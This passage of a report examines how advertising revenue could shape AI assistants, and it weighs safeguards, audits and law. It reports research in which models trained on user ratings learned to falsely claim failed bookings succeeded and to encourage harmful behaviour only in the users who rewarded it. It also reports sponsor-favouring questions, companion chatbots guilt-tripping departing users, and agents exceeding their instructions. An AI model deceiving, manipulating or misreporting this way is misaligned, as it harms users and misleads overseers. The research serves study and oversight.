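In the experiments so far, someone had told the model to promote a product. A company could get a similar result without such an instruction by training its model on a signal that rises with revenue.

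El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to sell electronics. For each product, the model wrote two sales pitches based on a description from Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches, and training made the model more likely to produce the more popular one. A second method also trained the model to predict the customers' reasons. El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on new products and had GPT-4o check the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product.

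| Model | Trained on | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Choices and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | Choices | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Choices and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. In all four sets of results, training added between one and five misleading pitches per thousand. The increase was largest for Qwen, whose sales barely rose, so the sales results are weak evidence that deception made the pitches sell.

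The improvement in selling carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou also trained the models to win engagement on social media, which is closer to the volume incentive, but the results were mixed. With the second method, the share of posts containing false information rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama.

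Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found much larger changes when they trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a flight, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see this and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant admits it. Without being told to steer users, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The false claims stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

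In another setting, users sought advice about personal problems, and only 2% of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. When the researchers had models from this setting write out their reasoning, it almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. An assistant trained on revenue might learn to pressure only the few users who respond to it, and averages over all users could miss this.

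Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and no real users took part. They found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than the leading assistants. Training over conversations of up to ten steps did not make the harm worse, a result they attribute to the limits of their training method. The experiment therefore gives little indication of whether a model would learn to prolong a conversation for a later reward. OpenAI also used ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

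Unlike *LLM-Auction*, neither experiment used ad revenue as the reward. Microsoft's *AdsWorldEngine* trains the system that selects ads, not the model that answers. Its developers trained one component to decide whether a conversation should get an ad, using thousands of conversations that people had labelled. The labelling guidelines rule out an ad when the assistant can simply do what the user asked. The developers found that product-related words could trigger an ad even when the user had no commercial goal, and that this bias was hard to remove.

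These experiments bear on the premise that revenue affects how a company trains its model. They show that rewarding a model for sales or approval can change how it talks in ways nobody intended, but they don't show that any company rewards its assistant for ad income.

### Drawing out information and prolonging the chat

The selection incentive would affect what an assistant asks before it recommends anything. Zhan and Such (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomized trial with 502 people. Those who talked to chatbots with system prompts designed to extract personal information revealed significantly more than those who talked to ordinary chatbots. The most effective prompts used social strategies, which also kept people's sense of risk low. An assistant that used these strategies might therefore not seem intrusive.

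A platform can also profit by having its assistant ask a question that favors the sponsor. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes a setup in which one model asks a simulated user a single question, and a separate recommender picks a product based on the answer without knowing who the sponsor is. In one example, the sponsor's headphones are more comfortable, the rival's are better in another respect, and both have the same battery life. If the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, a user who cares mainly about the rival's advantage may truthfully answer "comfort". The recommender then picks the sponsor's headphones, which fit the answer, even though the rival's would have suited the user better.

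Li compared three instructions for the model that asks the question, GPT-6 Sol, in 40 test cases:

| Instruction | Recommender chose the sponsored product |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but stay helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's | 70% |

The one-sided questions made the outcome worse for the simulated user in 12 cases and better in none. Checking only the final recommendation would have missed this. Another model judged 20 of these conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, including five where the product was a clearly worse match. It flagged the problem only when it judged whether the question had covered the important trade-off.

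The mild instruction had no effect on the choices in Li's experiment, whereas a suggestion influenced many models in the flight experiments. These results don't conflict, because Wu and colleagues asked their models to give sponsors priority, while Li's prompt only mentioned that the platform would benefit. Li also used a newer model and tested questions rather than recommendations. All 40 of Li's cases follow the same simple template, and the users' preferences were invented, so the percentages don't predict what would happen with real shoppers.

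Evidence on prolonging conversations comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A GPT model played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a message like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers identified six manipulative tactics. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and some carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

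Unlike the models in the other experiments, these chatbots were commercial products running as their companies had set them up. The replies alone can't show whether the companies wanted this behaviour, caused it by accident in training, or created characters who talk like needy people. People also use companion apps for the conversation itself, so the findings may not apply to assistants they use for tasks such as planning.

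The trial by Zhan and Such supports the premise that the assistant's messages affect what the platform learns about a user. Li's results also show that a question can affect which product wins even if the user's answer and the recommendation are both honest. The companion apps already send replies suited to prolonging a chat, although counting these replies doesn't measure how much longer people stay.

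### What deployed assistants do

No academic study appears to have compared ChatGPT's answers before and after OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026, or its answers on free and paid plans. The audit by Lurie and colleagues examined which simulated users saw ads, and SE Ranking covered only the plans that carry ads. SE Ranking found that answers rarely cite the advertiser, which is some evidence that advertising doesn't influence which sources ChatGPT cites. This finding doesn't address whether advertising affects the questions ChatGPT asks or the topics it chooses.

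Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The marketing agency noticed that its clients' visibility in ChatGPT had been changing since 1 December 2025. That was more than two months before the first ads ran, and OpenAI could have changed the product for many other reasons, so this is very weak evidence that advertising was the cause.

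*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined the answers that shoppers get. In September, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) 117 product questions written by real users, repeating each question three times. The table covers the answers that recommended a product or brand.

| Share of answers that | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
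|---|---|---|---|
| Express a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Call a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

ChatGPT asked clarifying questions less often than Gemini, even though ChatGPT carries ads and Google had no plans in January to put them in the Gemini app. This doesn't fit the idea that ads make assistants ask more questions, but it doesn't test that idea either, because the products differ in many other ways. The researchers also used ChatGPT without logging in, while OpenAI's US test showed ads only to logged-in users. ChatGPT's tendency to name a personal favourite could make steering more effective, but the study did not check whether its favourites were advertisers.

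The same audit shows why experiments on models can't establish how the public product behaves. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT's website and, moments later, to OpenAI's interface for software developers. On average, the two answers had only 12% of their cited websites in common, although the researchers couldn't confirm that both used the same model. Answers also vary by chance. For 22% of the questions, ChatGPT asked the user a question in some of the three attempts but not in others. A reliable comparison would have to repeat each question many times on the website or app that people use.

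OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day, so researchers could compare answers to the same questions on free accounts with and without ads. If both kinds of account use the same model, this would show whether ads affect answers as the assistant writes them, but not whether ad revenue had influenced the model's training.

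## Which safeguards address the incentive, and can outsiders check them?

OpenAI has made public promises about its ads, and any platform could adopt stricter rules. A useful safeguard must weaken at least one of the three incentives: selection (asking more questions so that the ad fits better), volume (prolonging the chat) or topic (steering towards commercially valuable subjects). It is much more useful if outsiders can tell when the company breaks it.

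### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI (2026), in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published its principles in January, before the first ads ran.

| Subject | OpenAI's wording | Incentive it limits | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer independence | "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." | Topic | In part, by comparing answers |
| Labelling | "Ads are always separate and clearly labeled." | None | Yes |
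| Privacy | "we never sell your data to advertisers" | None | Hardly |
| Sensitive topics | No ads "near sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" | Volume and topic, in those conversations | Yes, by testing prompts |
| Time spent | "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." | Volume | No |

Labelling is the easiest promise to check, and it has been kept. Every ad in SE Ranking's data appeared below the reply, according to Search Engine Land. But a label doesn't inform the user about the questions that came before the ad, and it may not change how a model sells. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, models that had to disclose sponsorship used nearly the same tactics as those that didn't, and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

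The privacy promise limits what advertisers see but does not limit what OpenAI learns, and none of the promises directly limits selection. Turning off personalization may even strengthen the incentive, because the ad system can then use only the current chat. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so the ad system there started with only the current chat.

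The rule on sensitive topics does more to address the incentive. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, exclude ads from conversations that show grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore earns no ad income directly from prolonging these conversations, where doing so could cause the most harm.

The boundary has moved, though. In January, OpenAI ruled out ads near "health", but its help page now refers to "personal health". Approved US advertisers can promote dental services, health insurance, credit cards and personal loans. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the ad rules changed four times between March and August. A boundary like this also creates a small incentive to steer conversations towards topics that allow ads. A conversation about serious financial hardship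 can't carry an ad, but one about comparing loans may, so the platform earns more if the assistant treats money trouble as a question of which loan to choose.

The time-spent pledge addresses volume most directly. OpenAI left it out when it restated the principles in February, but the company's help page still includes it. According to an opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), it is harder to keep than the other pledges. A company could keep it strictly and still pursue more messages or more frequent visits, since three short visits can carry as many ads as one long one. OpenAI still reports daily and weekly users as measures of growth, and it chose the HH version of GPT-4o partly because people came back to it more often. Outsiders can measure how long conversations last, but they can't observe what the company was aiming for.

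OpenAI also cites its own monitoring, reporting in August that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong, but it gave no figures. Its managers rank user trust above user value, advertiser value and revenue, in that order, according to Communicate Online. Outsiders cannot check that ranking, and new ad formats will test it. Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* describes OpenAI job listings for work on native and conversational ads, which would be harder to keep separate from the answers.

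### What separate systems rule out

If OpenAI's separate systems work as described, ChatGPT has no access to the ads shown with its replies unless a user shares one to ask about it. Winning the auction therefore can't lead the model to praise the city hotel, and advertisers can't buy a sentence in the reply. ChatGPT can refer back to a conversation about a shared ad in later chats if the user's settings allow it.

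ChatGPT's answers can still influence which ads appear. According to OpenAI's help page, when personalization is on, the ad system may use signals that include the current chat and the model's own personalized responses. If ChatGPT brings up old cities, for example, that can help a city hotel win the ad space.

Separation also doesn't stop revenue from influencing training or product tests. Such influence would break the promise of answer independence if "ads" means the advertising business, but not if it means individual ads. A clearer promise would rule out using any measure of ad income to train a model or decide whether to release it.

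### Rules for when ads appear

A platform could choose ads from the user's first message alone, before the assistant can ask questions that improve the match. This removes the selection incentive if the rule also excludes past chats. Otherwise, the assistant could gather information today for next week's ad. Part of the topic incentive remains, because a reply that praises museums makes people more likely to click a city hotel's ad underneath. Charging advertisers per view instead of per click would weaken this remaining incentive.

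Ads chosen early match users less well. In the holiday example, 10% of users clicked an ad chosen at turn one, compared with 13.5% at turn six. How much revenue the platform loses depends on the bidders and the reserve price. In the second-price examples above, it loses nothing with two bidders and no reserve, about 9% with two bidders and the best reserve, and more than three-quarters with ten equal bidders.

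Advertisers may be reluctant to accept worse matches. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) estimates that advertisers would have to pay about $0.26 per ChatGPT ad click to get the same return as on Google ads, while one known account paid $1.72. One account is weak evidence of typical prices, but if many advertisers are overpaying, OpenAI has a strong reason to improve its matching, and this rule would be expensive for it.

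Outsiders could test the rule without the platform's help. They would open pairs of new accounts, send the same first message from both at the same moment, and then mention museums in one and beaches in the other. If the platform ignores later messages, the museum accounts and the beach accounts should see the same mix of ads. The test needs many pairs because ads also vary by chance and with advertisers' budgets.

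A looser rule would instead fix when an ad may appear, for example only after the third reply. A platform that published and followed such a rule would give advertisers a timing commitment. But the platform would still want its assistant to learn as much as possible before the third reply, so the selection incentive remains. Outsiders can see when an ad appears but not when the auction ran. The rule would also prevent many sales, since most people seeking purchase advice in the study described earlier sent only one message about the purchase.

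A cap on ads per conversation limits the number of ads. The table shows a six-reply conversation in which each reply is equally likely to carry an ad. It uses Robinson's rate of 13%, which covers a range of topics, and Batista's rate of 51%, which is mostly for commercial prompts.

| Chance of an ad per reply | Ads per conversation, no cap | Ads per conversation, cap of one | Extra ads from a seventh reply, no cap | Extra ads from a seventh reply, cap of one |
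|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 17% | 10% |
| 51% | 3.06 | 0.99 | 17% | 1% |

In shopping conversations, the cap almost eliminates the reward for one more reply, but it also removes about two-thirds of the platform's ads. At the lower rate, it removes 27% of the ads and leaves more than half of the reward. Ads are easy to count, so outsiders could enforce the cap by publicizing breaches. The platform could still gain by encouraging people to start new conversations. A daily cap would prevent that.

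A cap can also make the selection incentive worse. If the platform can show only one ad per conversation, it again has to choose when to show it, as in Banchio and colleagues' model, and it may gain by waiting while the assistant asks more questions. A cap therefore works best when the platform also has to choose the ad based on the first message.

### Keeping revenue out of training and releases

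The most thorough remedy is to use neither ad revenue nor return visits when training models or deciding whether to release them. This would weaken all three incentives, because the way the assistant converses would no longer depend on how much money it brings in.

It would also deprive the company of useful information. People return to an assistant partly because it helps them, so a company that ignored return visits might release a worse product without noticing. As a compromise, the company could let a fall in return visits delay a release but never count a rise in its favour. Under that rule, HH's better return rate could not have helped it win. Staff would still need to know whether a new version had broken the ad display, but a separate team could check that after the decision.

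This kind of firewall can leak, because user ratings may favour replies that name products, and staff who know the company's revenue targets may prefer a more commercial assistant even without seeing any figures. It is also the hardest remedy for outsiders to verify, since a well-kept firewall and a broken one could produce very similar answers.

### How an outside audit could work

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines commercial influence as how much an intervention changes the likelihood that the system recommends a product. Users never see what the system would have recommended without the intervention, so an audit has to construct that case.

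Free ChatGPT accounts have an ad-free setting, so outsiders could test whether ads change the model's answers. An auditor could open several hundred free accounts, assign half of them at random to that setting, and send the same prompts from all of them at the same times. Random assignment matters because people who choose to turn ads off may use ChatGPT differently. The prompts should include shopping questions, questions with nothing to sell, and questions on sensitive topics.

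Each conversation should run in two ways. In one, the user's messages follow a fixed script, so any consistent difference comes from the assistant. In the other, a simulated user with fixed tastes, such as a museum-goer with $1,500 to spend, answers whatever the assistant asks. The second version shows how long the conversation lasts and which hotel it ends with. The auditor would then compare:

- how many questions the assistant asks, and whether they would help someone who wasn't going to buy anything
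- the length of the replies and the number of turns
- which topics come up, and which the assistant leaves out
- which brands it names, and whether those brands advertise on ChatGPT

A language model could do much of the classification, with people checking a sample. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, used a model this way to find undisclosed ads among the videos it collected. Omissions are harder to catch, because an entirely accurate answer can still leave out the city that would have suited the user best.

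The audit has to be large to detect a small change in how often a model asks clarifying questions. ChatGPT asked one in 82% of the shopping answers that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%, an auditor would need about 2,400 independent replies from each group, and a rise to 83% would take about 23,000 from each. Lurie and colleagues collected 127,801 conversations, so even the larger audit is feasible.

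Several other differences could look like an effect of ads. Accounts on the ad-free setting get fewer messages and may lack tools such as image generation, so the test conversations should be short and avoid those tools. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be worse, because the plans may use different models. OpenAI may also be testing new versions on some accounts, so the auditor should use many. The auditor should compare all the accounts in each group, not just the conversations where an ad appeared, since those are mostly about shopping. Publishing the prompts and settings would also help, because *Just Ask for a Table* warns that small choices in setting up such tests can change the results a lot.

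Even if the two groups got the same treatment, ad revenue could still have influenced the training of the model they share. To look for such an influence, the auditor could repeat the prompts after every release and compare the trend with that of an ad-free assistant, such as Claude. If ChatGPT's questions became more frequent and Claude's did not, advertising would be one possible explanation among many.

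Internal records could help narrow down those explanations. The most useful would be the reward signals and their weights, the figures staff saw when they approved each release, and the time and inputs of each auction. These would show whether anyone had considered ad income or return visits, and whether the versions that earned more tended to be chosen. OpenAI could also keep a small group of users on versions chosen without such figures, as a baseline. Outside inspection of an ad business has a precedent, since the judgment against Google already requires the company to report certain auction changes to a technical committee.

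### What the law covers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In its 2015 guide to native advertising (ads that resemble the content around them), the FTC applies this standard to labels and says people should be able to recognize an ad as an ad. An assistant that took money to recommend a hotel without disclosing it would be an obvious target, but one that asked an unnecessary question would not, because the question contains no false claim and does little measurable harm.

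A company's public promises give regulators more to enforce. OpenAI has promised not to train ChatGPT to maximize time spent, and if it did so anyway, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. A specific pledge is therefore more useful than a vague one, even if only an investigator with access to internal records could prove a breach. OpenAI has made no comparable pledge about how many questions ChatGPT asks, so the FTC has no similar promise to enforce against the selection incentive.

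The European Union has several relevant laws:

- **The Digital Services Act** requires online platforms to label ads and explain who paid for them and why the user is seeing them. It defines an ad as something the platform presents in return for payment to promote it. A question about beaches isn't an ad in this sense, because nobody paid for the question. The Act also bans manipulative interface design, but both rules cover services that spread users' content to the public, which a private chat may not do. Very large search engines have separate duties, including risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for approved researchers. These could provide some of the records an audit needs, but they apply only to services that the European Commission has designated.
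- **The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive** bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content, along with other practices that mislead consumers or distort their decisions. The Commission's 2021 guidance treats continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as one of the decisions it protects. An assistant that withheld an answer to keep someone chatting could therefore break this law, which comes closer to the volume incentive than any of the others.
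- **The AI Act** has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This can cover conversational style, but a slightly worse holiday would hardly count as significant harm. The Act's preamble also makes clear that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation.

None of these laws regulates when in a conversation a platform runs its auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* says it is unclear whether the FTC's guidelines or the Digital Services Act cover diffuse influence that builds up over time.

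In September 2025, the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how their companion chatbots work, including how they make money from user engagement. In June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, and New York had subpoenaed records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The subpoena may matter more for this question than any labeling rule, because investigators could use it to obtain documents that no outside test can reveal.

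Other federal activity has had a different focus. In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the investigation to AI agents that exceeded their instructions, not to ads. In July, the agency had asked for comments on a proposed policy about chatbots' answers, prompted by alleged political bias, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

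### Paying for assistants without ads

An assistant without ads has none of these advertising incentives, and anyone can check that it shows no ads. But its provider has to fund free use some other way, and the venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest in AI companies' growth, argues that subscriptions alone can't fund free access for a billion people. Few people seem willing to pay to avoid ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* puts the share who will switch to a paid plan at 6%. Without ads, the rest might face tighter limits, as users of OpenAI's free ad-free setting already do. This would affect people with less money most, although they may also see the most ads if the pattern that Lurie and colleagues found holds for real users.

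Subscriptions pressure companies to sell upgrades. When someone on the ad-free setting reaches the message limit, ChatGPT may show a banner offering a paid plan or a return to ads. A company could go further by setting the limit inconveniently low, or by training its assistant to give half an answer and mention that a better model could finish it. Charging by the message instead of a flat fee would bring back the volume incentive, and taking a commission on purchases would bring back the topic incentive even without ads.

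Sellers can also influence an assistant that takes no money from them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* cites an experiment in which manipulating the text of web pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera.

A company can also change its policy on ads. Forrester expects Anthropic's ad-free policy to be temporary. OpenAI has promised to always offer a plan without ads, but according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, it left open the possibility of ads in other paid plans.
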